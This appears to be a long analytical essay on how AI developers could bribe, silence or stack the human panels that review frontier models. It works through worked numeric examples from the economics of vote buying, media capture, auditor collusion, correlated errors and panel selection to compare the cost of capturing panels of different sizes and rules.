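Under majority rule, expanding a panel from five members to nine raises the price of capture by only about a quarter. The price grows roughly with the square root of the number of members, so it is only about 4 even for a panel of 101. If the charter fixes the threshold at three approvals, expanding the panel from five to nine lowers the price from 1.04 to 0.82. The price for a panel of five is 5 if approval must be unanimous, but 1.64 if one member may dissent.

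Some of these patterns hold for a much wider class of distributions. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that when a buyer needs k votes, the cheapest plan involves at least 3k/2 − 1 bribes, or the whole panel if it is smaller. A buyer who needs five votes out of nine would therefore bribe at least seven members, and more if their losses vary widely. They also prove that, unless the vote must be unanimous, multiplying the panel and the threshold by the same whole number raises the price by less than that multiple. Under unanimity, the price rises in proportion.

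The discount for bribing extra people disappears under some conditions, such as when every member is known to lose exactly 1/2. The buyer's cheapest safe plan on a panel of three is then to pay two members 1/2 each, for a total of 1, which is twice what a lone reviewer with the same loss would charge. With identical losses, members can settle into a pattern in which one accepts a small bribe and the other two refuse, each knowing that her vote decides the outcome.

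Private offers also remove the discount. A member who sees only her own offer can't trust a claim that the buyer has approached everyone, because the buyer could save money by dropping the surplus bribes. She therefore assumes that the buyer has bribed only as many members as it needs and that her vote is decisive. The price rises to k times the greatest possible loss, where k is 3 for a majority of five and 5 for a majority of nine.

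Illegal payments are seldom public, so this result makes the cheap version less worrying for cash bribes. It is still a concern for legal favours, because if a developer is widely known to hire or fund friendly reviewers, every panel member can see that her colleagues could get the same reward.

The cost also depends on the timing of the vote. If members vote one after another and can see earlier votes, it is n/(n − k + 1), or 1.67 for a five-member panel deciding by majority and 1.8 for a nine-member one. By this formula, voting in turn makes capture more expensive for majority panels of up to 21 members and cheaper for larger ones. On large panels, early voters accept bribes and rely on later voters to block the proposal.

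### One member at a time

A developer can also approach members separately, before any vote. Chen and Zápal (2021), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, study a leader who visits committee members in turn and offers each something in return for committing to vote yes. Everyone knows how much each member would lose and can see what has happened so far. The leader never returns to a member who has refused.

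Suppose five members would each lose $1 million if a proposal passes, three votes are enough to pass it, and the leader would gain $10 million. If the first member refuses the leader's offer to pay her if the proposal passes, the leader can still afford to buy three of the other four votes. Her refusal would only delay the result, so she accepts a sum close to zero. The next two members are in the same position, so the leader gets three votes for almost nothing.

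The leader's threat to go elsewhere is credible only if the leader's gain exceeds the combined losses of the k least opposed members. The gain must therefore be more than $3 million with five members and more than $5 million with nine. Above that level, the price is near zero in both cases. If the voting threshold stays fixed, a larger committee makes the leader's task easier because there are more people to turn to. Under unanimity, the leader needs every member and has to pay each one her full loss.

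A leader who pays up front can succeed with a smaller gain than one who promises to pay later. Suppose three members would lose $2 million, $3 million and $4 million if a policy passed, two votes are enough to pass it, and the leader would gain $4 million. Promises fail because the two cheapest votes cost $5 million together. But if the leader pays the first member $2 million up front, that money is gone whatever happens next, and the leader would still gain by paying up to $4 million for one more vote. The leader could buy the second member's vote for $3 million, so the third member can't stop the policy by refusing. She therefore accepts almost nothing, and the leader pays about $2 million in total.

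Chen and Zápal describe an earlier model by Genicot and Ray (2006) with a similar pattern. In that model, a buyer makes up-front offers to identical people, and each one who signs leaves the others with a worse alternative. The buyer pays the first few properly and the rest very little. The buyer ends up worse off if it can return to people who refused, because they hold out for more.

Chen and Zápal show that when the leader uses promises, the nearly free outcome can survive even if each deal is kept confidential from the other members. Requiring the leader to make all the offers at the same time does protect the committee, because the leader then has no remaining members to use as a threat. In that case k members receive their full losses, which come to $3 million in the panel of five and $5 million in the panel of nine. A review panel could copy this by requiring a developer to make any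 offer of work, funding or access to all members at once.

### A rival buyer

In the models so far, nobody bids against the developer. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) let two opposing buyers move in turn. The first buyer bribes more members than it needs, so that the second has to win back several of them. Louis-Sidois and Musolff discuss this model, as do Chen and Zápal.

Suppose panel members don't care about the outcome and sell to the higher bidder, and a rival company would pay up to $10 million to stop a release that needs three votes out of five. If the developer bribes only three members, the rival has to win back just one, so the developer must pay each of the three $10 million, or $30 million in total. If the developer bribes all five, the rival has to win back three, so about $3.3 million each is enough and the total falls to $16.7 million. Against the same rival, bribing every member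 costs $18 million for a panel of nine under majority rule and $50 million for a panel of five under unanimity.

Without the rival, members like these would sell their votes for almost nothing. A rival with $10 million therefore adds far more to the price than four extra members do. The rival may not be acting in the public's interest, though. A competitor that pays reviewers to refuse a safe model is also trying to capture the panel.

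The form of payment matters here too, but in the opposite direction. Chen and Zápal report that Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) found that competing buyers may offer voters substantial sums when they promise payments that depend on the outcome, but pay very little when they pay up front. A buyer who pays up front has spent the money even if the other side wins, which discourages a bidding war. Voters in Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky's model, unlike those in Chen and Zápal's, don't act strategically.

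### Secret votes and published tallies

Hiding individual votes takes away the information that several of these schemes need. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, work out how much this is worth. Take a voter who would lose L if the proposal passed. Let d be the probability that her vote decides the outcome, and let r be the amount by which voting yes raises the probability that she receives the bribe. She votes yes if the briber promises her at least

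L × d/r.

Suppose a member of a five-person panel would lose $1 million and thinks that each colleague has an 80% chance of approving, independently of the others. Under majority rule her vote decides the outcome with probability 15.4%. The smallest promise that wins her over depends on what the developer will learn:

| What the developer sees | r | Smallest promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every member's vote | 1 | $154,000 |
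| The number of votes on each side | 0.41 | $375,000 |
| Only the decision | 0.154 | $1 million |

In the middle row, the developer has no better option than to pay her when the count is five to zero. On a small panel, such a count reveals everyone's vote anyway.

Secrecy also changes the effect of enlarging the panel. If all nine members of a larger panel hold the same beliefs, each vote has only a 4.6% chance of deciding the outcome. Going from five members to nine roughly halves the promises needed for a majority when votes are visible, from $461,000 to $229,000, but raises them by two thirds when votes are secret, from $3 million to $5 million. These figures hold members' beliefs fixed.

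Breckenridge and colleagues estimated the effect with 3,582 past votes from 30 decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. They simulated a briber who wanted a 90% chance of reversing each result. Publishing only the winner made bribery 2.9 times as expensive, on average, as publishing every individual vote, and 14.2 times as expensive where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. Publishing the winner with a slightly randomised tally multiplied the cost by at least 1.5 in the full set and at least 4.1 in that subset.

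The average gain was small because a few large holders dominated most of the votes. If one person holds more than half the tokens, the result reveals her vote. Expert panels usually give members equal votes, so they are more like the cases with the larger gain. But the simulation relied on guesses about voters' preferences based on how they had voted, and none of the voters were reviewers with careers at stake.

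The estimate also assumes that voters can't prove how they voted. The scrambled votes in *Accord* violate this assumption, since a juror can unscramble hers for the briber. In a small group, a colleague may tell the developer how each member voted.

Dal Bó finds that a briber who sees only the vote count cannot capture a three-member panel for free. With five or more members, some sets of offers make approval the only stable result in which nobody votes at random. But every member has to know all the offers and follow a long chain of reasoning, and some of the promised money goes to people who vote no. Dal Bó doubts that this scheme would work in practice.

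### Members who care about their own votes

Secrecy has a drawback if members fear being seen to approve something harmful. In the example of the neighbours, suppose voting yes costs each of them $50,000 in conscience or reputation, on top of the $100,000 she loses if the sale goes through. The builder can no longer win for free, because he must pay for every yes vote, even one that isn't pivotal. His cheapest plan is to pay all three neighbours $50,000 each, or $150,000 in total, and promise more to anyone who turns out to be pivotal.

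By the same reasoning, a majority panel of five costs $200,000 to capture and one of nine costs $300,000, because the builder has to compensate k + 1 members for their personal costs. Chen and Zápal similarly find that a leader who approaches members in turn has to add the personal cost to every offer. When members bear personal costs, extra members raise the price even if the briber can use the most sophisticated contracts.

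If the $50,000 is purely reputational, a secret ballot removes it but also stops the builder from singling out pivotal votes. He then pays two neighbours about $100,000 each, so the price rises from $150,000 to $200,000. If reputation is worth $200,000 to each neighbour, the price is $600,000 under open voting but still only $200,000 under a secret ballot. A secret ballot is therefore better when members have little to lose by being seen to vote badly.

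Dal Bó's own comparison is more favourable to secrecy because he assumes that the public replaces the entire committee after a bad decision, so every member's reputation suffers even when votes are secret. Under that assumption, a committee is never cheaper to capture when it votes by secret ballot than when it votes openly. Open voting still lets the public remove corrupt members and keep honest ones. He recommends secrecy unless individual accountability is strong and comes from people who can recognise a bad decision. Outsiders who can't see a developer's test results will often struggle to recognise one.

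### Which assumptions decide the answer

The table shows the main cases on one scale. Each member loses 1 if the panel approves, except in the two rows where her loss is uncertain and could be anything up to 1.

| How the developer pays | Lone reviewer | 3 of 5 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only for pivotal votes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| By promises to one member at a time | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5 |
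| A public price per vote, losses uncertain | 1 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 5 |
| A private price per vote, losses uncertain | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Only if the panel approves, by simultaneous offers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| For every yes vote, and more if it is pivotal, when voting yes itself costs a member 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The voting threshold has the most dependable effect on the price. Requiring unanimity restores the full price in every row, though it can waste information when honest reviewers make mistakes.

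Under majority rule, whether extra members raise the price depends on when the developer has to pay. Name-Correa and Yildirim's developer pays whenever the panel approves, and a member's chance of being pivotal affects her bribe and the harm equally. Dal Bó's briber also promises each member her full loss, but has to pay only in a situation that never arises. Louis-Sidois and Musolff's buyer pays for every vote it buys, but each costs less because no single vote is likely to decide the outcome.

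Majority panels that review AI developers seem closer to the top of the table than to the middle. A developer that works with its reviewers for months can learn who is sceptical, talk to them separately and often find out how they voted. Reviewers also sign reports under their own names and need other clients and colleagues to trust them, which could move these panels towards the bottom row. If reviewers have little to lose personally, adding four members to a majority panel may raise the price very little.

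## Collusion when every member can report alone

On a reporting panel, a flaw comes out if even one member who knows of it refuses the developer's bribe, much as one refusal blocks a release on a voting panel that requires unanimity. When the others who know of the flaw keep quiet, each member's choice determines whether it comes out. Each is therefore pivotal, so the developer saves nothing by using Dal Bó's scheme of paying only pivotal members.

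Unlike a vote, though, a member's silence costs the developer nothing if that member hasn't found the flaw. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of finding it, independently of the others. On average, 1.5 members of a five-member panel will find it, and 2.7 of a nine-member panel. The chance that nobody finds it falls from 17% with five members to 4% with nine, and the chance that exactly one member does, leaving the developer only one person to silence, falls from 36% to 16%.

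### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model a government that pays news outlets to keep quiet. When a bad politician holds office, the outlets may obtain proof that she is bad. Those that publish it share an audience worth a. The politician gains r from staying in office and offers each outlet a payment for silence. Each dollar of benefit to an outlet costs her τ (tau) dollars, because legal limits and roundabout methods waste some of the money.

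The same reasoning applies to evaluators. Suppose that hiding a flaw is worth $100 million to a developer, and that an evaluator who alone revealed it would gain $15 million in grants, clients and reputation. To keep a five-member panel quiet, the developer must pay each member $15 million, even though each would gain only $3 million if all five published. A member who receives an offer knows that the developer would pay only if it expected everyone to accept, so if she refuses, she expects to be the only one to speak and to gain the full $15 million. Silencing all five therefore costs $75 million. Nine members would cost $135 million, which is more than the secret is worth, so the developer would make no offers.

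In general, buying silence pays when

n × τ × a ≤ r.

In this example τ is 1, and the developer would buy the silence of six members but not of seven. Adding a sixth member therefore raises the amount the developer pays without making disclosure any more likely. If rules against conflicts of interest raised τ to 2, four members would be enough to prevent the deal.

The price of silencing a panel depends heavily on what each reviewer gains by speaking. Newspapers can sell bad news, but an evaluator who publishes it may lose work. If speaking alone would earn her $15 million but lose her $12 million in future contracts, her net gain is $3 million, and the developer can silence nine members for $27 million. If she would lose $15 million or more in contracts, she gains nothing by speaking, and the developer doesn't have to pay for silence however large the panel is.

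A developer can also offer access instead of money. Besley and Prat consider a government that offers interviews to friendly media outlets, where each interview is worth less as more outlets get one. Suppose access to a developer's systems is worth $60 million in total, divided equally among the evaluators who have it, and a member can get $15 million by revealing the flaw. Three members would keep quiet because each gets $20 million from access, but with five members each would get only $12 million and would do better by revealing the flaw. A larger panel gives less protection if access keeps its value when others have it too, as it may for researchers who study different questions about the same model.

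Besley and Prat compare their theory with data from 88 countries. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years in countries where the top five newspapers held more than three quarters of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse in the countries with concentrated markets. As they acknowledge, the comparison can't establish cause, because authoritarian rulers tend both to stay in power and to restrict the press.

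Counting published scandals wouldn't show whether the press is independent either. In an extension of the model, politicians steal less when the press is more likely to catch them, so a country with few scandals may have a very independent press or a very obedient one. It is equally hard to tell whether a reviewer who never publishes a serious flaw is independent.

### An auditor who hides evidence

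Newspapers choose what to publish for their readers, but an auditor usually reports to a party that pays her, such as a government or a company's shareholders. That party can change her incentives.

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the example of a factory owner, a production engineer and a worker. The engineer examines a sample of the worker's pieces and learns how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. If nobody can make side payments, an engineer on a flat salary has no reason to lie, and the owner can cut the worker's pay when she reports many faults.

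Once the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both can gain by avoiding those pay cuts. If reporting the faults would cost the worker $1,000, he can offer her $500 to leave them out. In Tirole's simplest case, this makes the engineer useless, and the owner wouldn't hire her. She regains some of her value if the owner later observes something related to quality and ties her pay to it. A government could similarly hold back part of an auditor's fee until a model had been in use for a year, although many dangerous flaws would not appear in that time.

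The more direct remedy is to pay the auditor for reporting bad news. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, explain why this is expensive with one auditor. If a firm would lose $10 million when she reports the truth, it will pay up to $10 million for a false report, so the reward must match that. The auditor then receives all the money that her honesty saves. Heavier penalties on the firm don't solve the problem by themselves, because they also raise the bribe it will pay. Kofman and Lawarrée make this point about company managers in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993).

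A firm can also pay an auditor in advance to stop looking. She then has no evidence to hide, and her report that she found nothing is true. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this kind of collusion to Tirole's model and find that the remedy is to widen the gap between her pay for a report with evidence and her pay for an empty one. If evidence is easy to gather and likely to turn up, the ordinary precautions against hidden evidence are enough. Testing an AI model for rare and subtle behaviour is slow and often finds nothing, so reviewers have more opportunity to take money for not looking.

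### Auditors who check each other

Kofman and Lawarrée show that hiring a second auditor can make it much cheaper to keep auditors honest, even if both would take bribes. Both learn the truth and hold proof of it. If one reports the problem and the other doesn't, the principal (the person who hired them) rewards the honest one and punishes the liar. If their reports agree, neither gets anything extra.

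The firm with $10 million at stake can now offer each auditor at most $5 million. Suppose the reward and the punishment are each worth $6 million. The table gives each auditor's payoff, in millions of dollars.

| | Colleague reports the truth | Colleague lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She reports the truth | 0 | 6 |
| She lies | −1 | 5 |

Telling the truth is better for her in both columns, so both auditors do it, although each would be $5 million richer if both lied. Collusion fails because the punishment is at least as large as the bribe and the reward is larger than the bribe. The principal never pays the reward, because honest reports agree.

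The reward must not exceed the firm's stake. Otherwise the firm could arrange for one auditor to lie and the other to expose him, and share the reward with them. The auditors must also be unable to talk to each other, which Kofman and Lawarrée think reasonable when the principal can draw them from a large pool. But few people can evaluate frontier AI models, and many of them know one another.

With more auditors, the firm has to divide its money among more people, so the reward for reporting can be smaller. If the stake is $1 billion, the reward must exceed $500 million for two auditors and about $111 million for nine. Few governments would promise an individual reviewer even $111 million.

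Hiring two auditors every time is also expensive, so the principal might send a second one only occasionally, after the first has reported. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, this stops collusion if the principal sometimes tells the second auditor, without the firm's knowledge, that she is second. It doesn't stop collusion if the principal always tells the auditors their order or never does. An auditor who knows that a colleague has already lied is sure of a reward for exposing him, so she demands a large bribe. The firm doesn't know whether she has this information, and after paying her colleague it can't profitably offer her enough.

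### Dividing the evidence

The principal can also limit what each auditor knows. According to Kofman and Lawarrée, Laffont and Martimort (1994) study two auditors who may both collude, and find that the gains from a corrupt deal grow faster than the information behind it. Dividing the work leaves each auditor with less information and less discretion to trade for a bribe.

A made-up example shows how dividing the evidence between reviewers could help. A developer has two flaws. Hiding one is worth $2 million if the other comes out, while hiding both is worth $10 million. A reviewer who finds both can sell her silence for up to $10 million, so the reward for honesty has to match that. If two reviewers find one flaw each, and each expects the other to report, the developer will pay neither of them more than $2 million. Rewards of slightly over $2 million each, or about $4 million in total,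 are enough. But dividing the evidence stops working if the developer can negotiate with both reviewers at once, because it can offer each of them $4 million on condition that both keep quiet.

Dividing the work also means that fewer people know about any one flaw. In the earlier example, with $15 million per member and $100 million at stake, if nine reviewers each test a separate area, hiding a flaw costs only $15 million, the same as with a single reviewer. If they work in groups of three and the whole group finds a flaw, hiding it costs $45 million. If all nine find it, the cost rises to $135 million, which deters the developer. But if all nine test every area, they may not test any of them thoroughly.

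Skill matters for the same reason. Besley and Prat allow some outlets to be better at investigation than others, so only the best outlets discover a well-hidden scandal, and the government needs to pay only them. In the evaluator example, the developer can afford to silence six members, so any flaw that only the six best reviewers can find will stay hidden. The panel can expose only flaws that the seventh-best reviewer is skilled enough to find. Adding several weak reviewers to a panel of six strong ones does not help expose the flaws that only the strong ones can find.

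### The risk of making an offer

A member who refuses a bribe may tell a journalist or the police, a risk not included in the analysis so far. If each member who receives an offer reveals it with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that all the offers stay secret is 0.9^n, where n is the number of members approached.

| Panel size | Majority vote: members approached | Chance of secrecy | Reporting panel: members approached | Chance of secrecy |
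| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 0.81 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.39 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.53 | 11 | 0.31 |

The table assumes that every member of the reporting panel has found the flaw. If we ignore the cost of the bribes, a developer with $1 billion to gain would approach three such members unless it expected to lose more than about $2.7 billion if exposed. With eleven members, an expected loss of about $460 million if exposed would be enough to stop it.

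The risk of being reported also raises the bribe each member would want. Albino and colleagues estimate a regulator's cost of granting a favour as RA + I, where R is the risk of detection, A is what she stands to lose and I is the value she places on her integrity. Suppose a reviewer would lose $5 million if any colleague revealed the scheme. If we ignore integrity, she would want at least $950,000 with two colleagues, when the risk is 19%, and about $3.3 million with ten, when it is 65%. Bribing every member would cost $2.85 million on a panel of three and about $36 million on a panel of eleven, more than twelve times as much.

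These figures apply better to a crude bribe than to a legal favour. Few people would report an invitation to a conference or a hint about future work. If each member has a 1% chance of revealing such an approach, it stays secret 97% of the time with three members and 90% of the time with eleven.

### Members who keep meeting

A developer can pay a member less per review to keep quiet if she expects to review more of its models. Suppose she could gain $4 million by reporting a flaw, after which the developer would never pay her again. She would want $4 million to keep quiet if she served only once, but if she expected to review ten models, $400,000 for each would add up to the same amount. The table gives the total that the developer must pay per review, in millions of dollars, if a member's chance of staying on the panel is the same after each review.

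| Reviews a member expects to do | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.6 |

By this calculation, the developer would pay less per review to silence nine long-serving members than to silence three who serve once. Repeated dealings also make the developer's promises easier to believe. Tirole suggests that organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post partly to break up such relationships.

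Members can also enforce silence among themselves by excluding a colleague who speaks out or by trading favours, as collusion rings in academic peer review do. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) write in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that economists expect collusion to last when the participants are few, deal with each other repeatedly, can see who has broken the agreement, and can punish that person. A larger panel makes it harder to identify the source of a leak, and anonymous reporting makes it harder still.

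Newcomers disrupt these arrangements. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market, where three companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012, then launched low-cost brands to compete with it. On a review panel, each newcomer is also someone else who might expose the scheme. Over ten reviews, a developer has to approach five people on a permanent panel of five, 14 if one member changes after each review, and 50 if the whole panel changes. If each person has a 10% chance of exposing the scheme, the probability that it stays secret is 59%, 23% and 0.5% respectively. Replacing the whole panel would be a poor choice for embedded evaluators, who need time to learn how a developer's systems work, but replacing one member at a time keeps most of the panel's experience.

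### Rewards for the first to confess

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering immunity to the first company that confesses. In the European truck cartel, MAN revealed the scheme and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, according to Idowu and colleagues. Manufacturers that cooperated after MAN received smaller reductions. The same rule on a review panel could let the first member to confess keep her licence while the others lost theirs. It should work better on a large panel, where each member has more colleagues who might confess before her. The truck case is only modest evidence that immunity deters collusion, because the cartel ran for years before MAN came forward, and a cartel remains unknown if no member confesses.

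A cash reward for reporting can make a panel as expensive to bribe as adding members would. In the example with $100 million at stake, the developer could silence five reviewers for $75 million. If a reviewer who exposed her colleagues' silence also received $6 million, each would want $21 million and the total would rise to $105 million, the same as for seven members without the reward. Idowu and colleagues report that American schemes that pay informants a share of the fines appear to produce substantially more good tips. Those schemes reward people for exposing firms, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers who would have to expose one another.

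### When nobody believes a lone report

Besley and Prat assume that outlets publish only what they can prove and that one report is enough to inform everyone. Findings about AI models are often easier to dispute. A developer can reply that the test was unrealistic or that the reviewer misread the results, and can point to the reviewer's colleagues who reported nothing.

Suppose that 10% of releases have a serious flaw, that each member reports a real flaw half the time, and that each raises a false alarm about a safe model 5% of the time. An outsider who can't check the evidence, and who assumes that the silent members are honest, should then believe in the flaw with these probabilities:

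| Members who report a flaw | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 8% | under 1% |
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 11% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% | 70% |

A lone report carries less weight on a larger panel because more people have apparently looked and found nothing. If five of the nine members have found a flaw, the developer doesn't need to silence all five. It can bribe three and dismiss the other two as mistaken, so the reporting panel starts to behave like a voting panel. Outsiders would give less weight to the other members' silence if they had some reason to suspect bribery.

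A publication veto removes the protection altogether, because a developer that can block a report doesn't have to bribe anyone, however many members have found the flaw. Even a narrow redaction can do harm if it removes the proof and leaves a claim that others can dispute. Members who need their employer's consent to publish have a similar problem, because the developer can silence the whole team by winning over whoever gives that consent.

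### False alarms

The power to report alone also lets a single member damage a safe release. If each member independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23% on a panel of five and 37% on a panel of nine. If the public learns to ignore these warnings, real ones will be less effective too.

A competitor may want a false alarm. It would need a majority to block a release by vote, but on a reporting panel it needs only one member, and it can choose whoever is cheapest to bribe. Adding members gives it more people to try, which can make this kind of capture easier but not harder. A dishonest reviewer could also act alone and demand money from the developer by threatening to publish a false accusation. Kofman and Lawarrée exclude such blackmail by assuming that an auditor can't falsify evidence without the firm's help.

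Punishing members for reports that turn out to be wrong would discourage lies, but it would also discourage an honest reviewer who has found something worrying but isn't sure of it yet. It seems better to require that a report include enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the test. A competitor could still pay someone to raise an alarm, but the alarm would not last long if nobody else could reproduce the flaw.

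## Shared ties, shared errors and unequal effort

In most of the models so far, panel members are unconnected, form their own views and do their own work. Real members may share an employer, read the same documents or leave the hard testing to a colleague. A panel of nine may then be little harder to mislead or capture than a panel of two.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and their errors are independent, the group's accuracy rises toward 100% as more members join. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

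Panel members can make the same errors even if they vote in secret without discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), common causes such as shared evidence or a shared method can lead people who have never met to make the same mistake. Suppose the evidence is clear for five releases in six and misleading for the other one. Each member is right 80% of the time when the evidence is clear and 20% of the time when it is misleading, which still averages 70%. A majority of five is now right 79% of the time and a majority of nine 82%. Even a huge panel can't do better than 83%, because it will almost always be wrong about the releases with misleading evidence.

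### The effective number of members

Suppose each of n members estimates how dangerous a model is, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If every pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), the sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average estimate:

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

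m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so m is the panel's effective number of members. With a correlation of 0.3, five members count as about 2.3 and forty count as about 3.1. However large the panel, m stays below 1/ρ, or about 3.3 in this case.

| Correlation | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members | 40 members | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 40 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 10 |
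| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula uses the average correlation, which is a poor guide to who controls the vote. Suppose three firms each supply three of a panel's nine members, and colleagues always agree while members from different firms vote independently. The average correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is 3. A developer that needs five votes has to win over two firms. Now suppose one firm supplies five members and the other four members have no ties to anyone. The effective number is almost the same, at 2.8, but the developer needs to win over only that one firm. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes the similar point that, on panels of AI judges, average measures of independence can miss the close cases in which a single vote matters.

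### One report for every member

Much of what a panel knows about a model comes from the developer, so the developer can mislead every member at once without bribing anyone. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2017) studies a committee that hears from an informed expert who always wants the same decision. The expert can't lie, but can decide in advance how much detail to give. Each member also has a private reading of the case, which may be wrong.

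Suppose 40% of releases are safe enough to approve and each member's reading is right 80% of the time. The developer reports only "pass" or "fail", and sets the pass mark so that all the safe releases pass, along with the least dangerous of the unsafe ones. The unsafe releases that pass make up just under 10% of all releases, so slightly more than four in five of the releases that pass are safe. Even a member with an unfavourable reading still thinks a release that passed is slightly more likely to be safe than not, because she knows that one reading in five is wrong. Every member therefore approves every release that passes, and the panel is right about 90% of the time whatever its size.

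Without the developer's report, a lone reviewer would be right 80% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%. The report helps the lone reviewer but makes the larger panels less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues find that, with such an expert, a committee of more than five is never better than the best smaller one. The expert's report always lowers accuracy in committees of seven or more.

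These results assume that members vote without discussing the case. If nine members compared their private readings before voting, they could identify many of the unsafe releases that had passed. They could also ask for the full test results instead of only a pass or fail.

### One act that captures many

Shared ties have a similar effect on capture. In the earlier calculation, a developer captures each member independently with probability 0.2. If there is now a 30% chance that all the members follow one funder's wishes, and the developer can capture that funder also with probability 0.2, the correlation between any two members being captured is 0.3.

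| | 3 of 5 votes | 5 of 9 votes | 5 of 5 votes | 9 of 9 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent members | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.03% | under 0.0001% |
| Possible common funder | 10.1% | 7.4% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

If panel members might share a funder, the risk of capture is at least 6% (0.3 × 0.2), however many members the panel has. Requiring unanimity can't help if pressure through the funder can control every vote.

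An employer, an appointing officer or a respected chair could take the funder's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Boland and colleagues in which each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose members copy the chair half the time and would otherwise approve a particular bad release with probability 0.2. If the developer captures the chair, each of the other members approves with probability 0.6. The release then wins a majority 82% of the time on a panel of five and 83% on a panel of nine.

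When one act can capture the whole panel, a unanimous verdict is less reassuring. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that in such cases a court may do best to distrust a unanimous vote to convict and trust a conviction with some dissent. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, followed such a rule. Suppose that a developer has captured 2% of panels, and that each member of an honest panel approves a given release with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the panel approves unanimously, the chance that the developer has captured it is 6% for a panel of five and 13% for a panel of nine. The chance is higher for the larger panel because nine honest members would all approve less often than five.

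### When the developer picks the panel

Suppose 40 experts are qualified to review a risky release, and 12 of them would honestly approve it. The table gives the probability that a majority of the panel approves under three ways of choosing its members.

| Selection method | 5 members | 9 members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery among all 40 | 15% | 7% |
| Lottery after the developer strikes out 10 sceptics | 30% | 23% |
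| Developer picks every member | 100% | 100% |

If the developer picks every member, it can fill a panel of up to 12 with people who will approve, which secures approval even if the vote must be unanimous. Under majority rule, it has enough favourable experts to control a panel of up to 23, so enlarging the panel within that limit only adds to the wage bill.

The developer doesn't need to predict every expert's vote correctly. If 70% of its guesses are right and its errors are independent, it gets a favourable majority 84% of the time on a panel of five and 90% of the time on a panel of nine. These figures follow from Condorcet's theorem, which here favours the developer. Published papers, past reviews and a few informal conversations might well be enough to guess right 70% of the time.

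The same problem arises when a developer hires an auditing firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and a cooling-off period for people moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction. These rules limit some of the developer's options, but it could still choose an auditor who honestly shares its views and has no financial ties to disclose.

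### Too few independent experts

Someone other than the developer could choose the panel, but would have few people to choose from. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them, and AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. A former employee may therefore know where to look for a flaw and also lose money if she finds one. No one seems to have published a count of how many qualified reviewers hold shares in a developer.

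Suppose 24 of the 40 experts in the earlier example hold shares in a developer, work for one or depend on one for contracts. If three developers each need a separate panel of nine, the organisers must find 27 people, but only 16 are free of conflicts. They could appoint some people to more than one panel, which would create new ties between the panels. They could also accept people with conflicts of interest or people who know less.

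Adding less capable members can make a panel less accurate. Suppose everyone has an equal vote and errors are independent. If five members are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right 94% of the time. Adding four members who are right only 55% of the time lowers that to 90%. A larger panel might still be harder to capture, so the organisers may have to choose between accuracy and protection from capture.

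Brundage and colleagues call for a rapid increase in the number of auditors without a loss of quality. Their own author list shows how small the field is, since it includes people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess OpenAI. Experienced auditors naturally help to write proposals for auditing. But if the same few organisations train the newcomers, the number of reviewers could grow much faster than the effective number.

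### Leaving the work to others

Even capable and independent members may not all investigate. Suppose a panel decides by majority, and a correct decision is worth $1 million to each member. A member who investigates gets the right answer 80% of the time, while one who doesn't guesses and is right half the time. If all her colleagues investigate, her answer matters only when they split evenly. In that case, investigating raises the chance of a correct decision by 30 percentage points.

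| Panel size | Chance that the others split evenly | Value to her of investigating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | does not apply | $300,000 |
| 3 | 32% | $96,000 |
| 5 | 15% | $46,000 |
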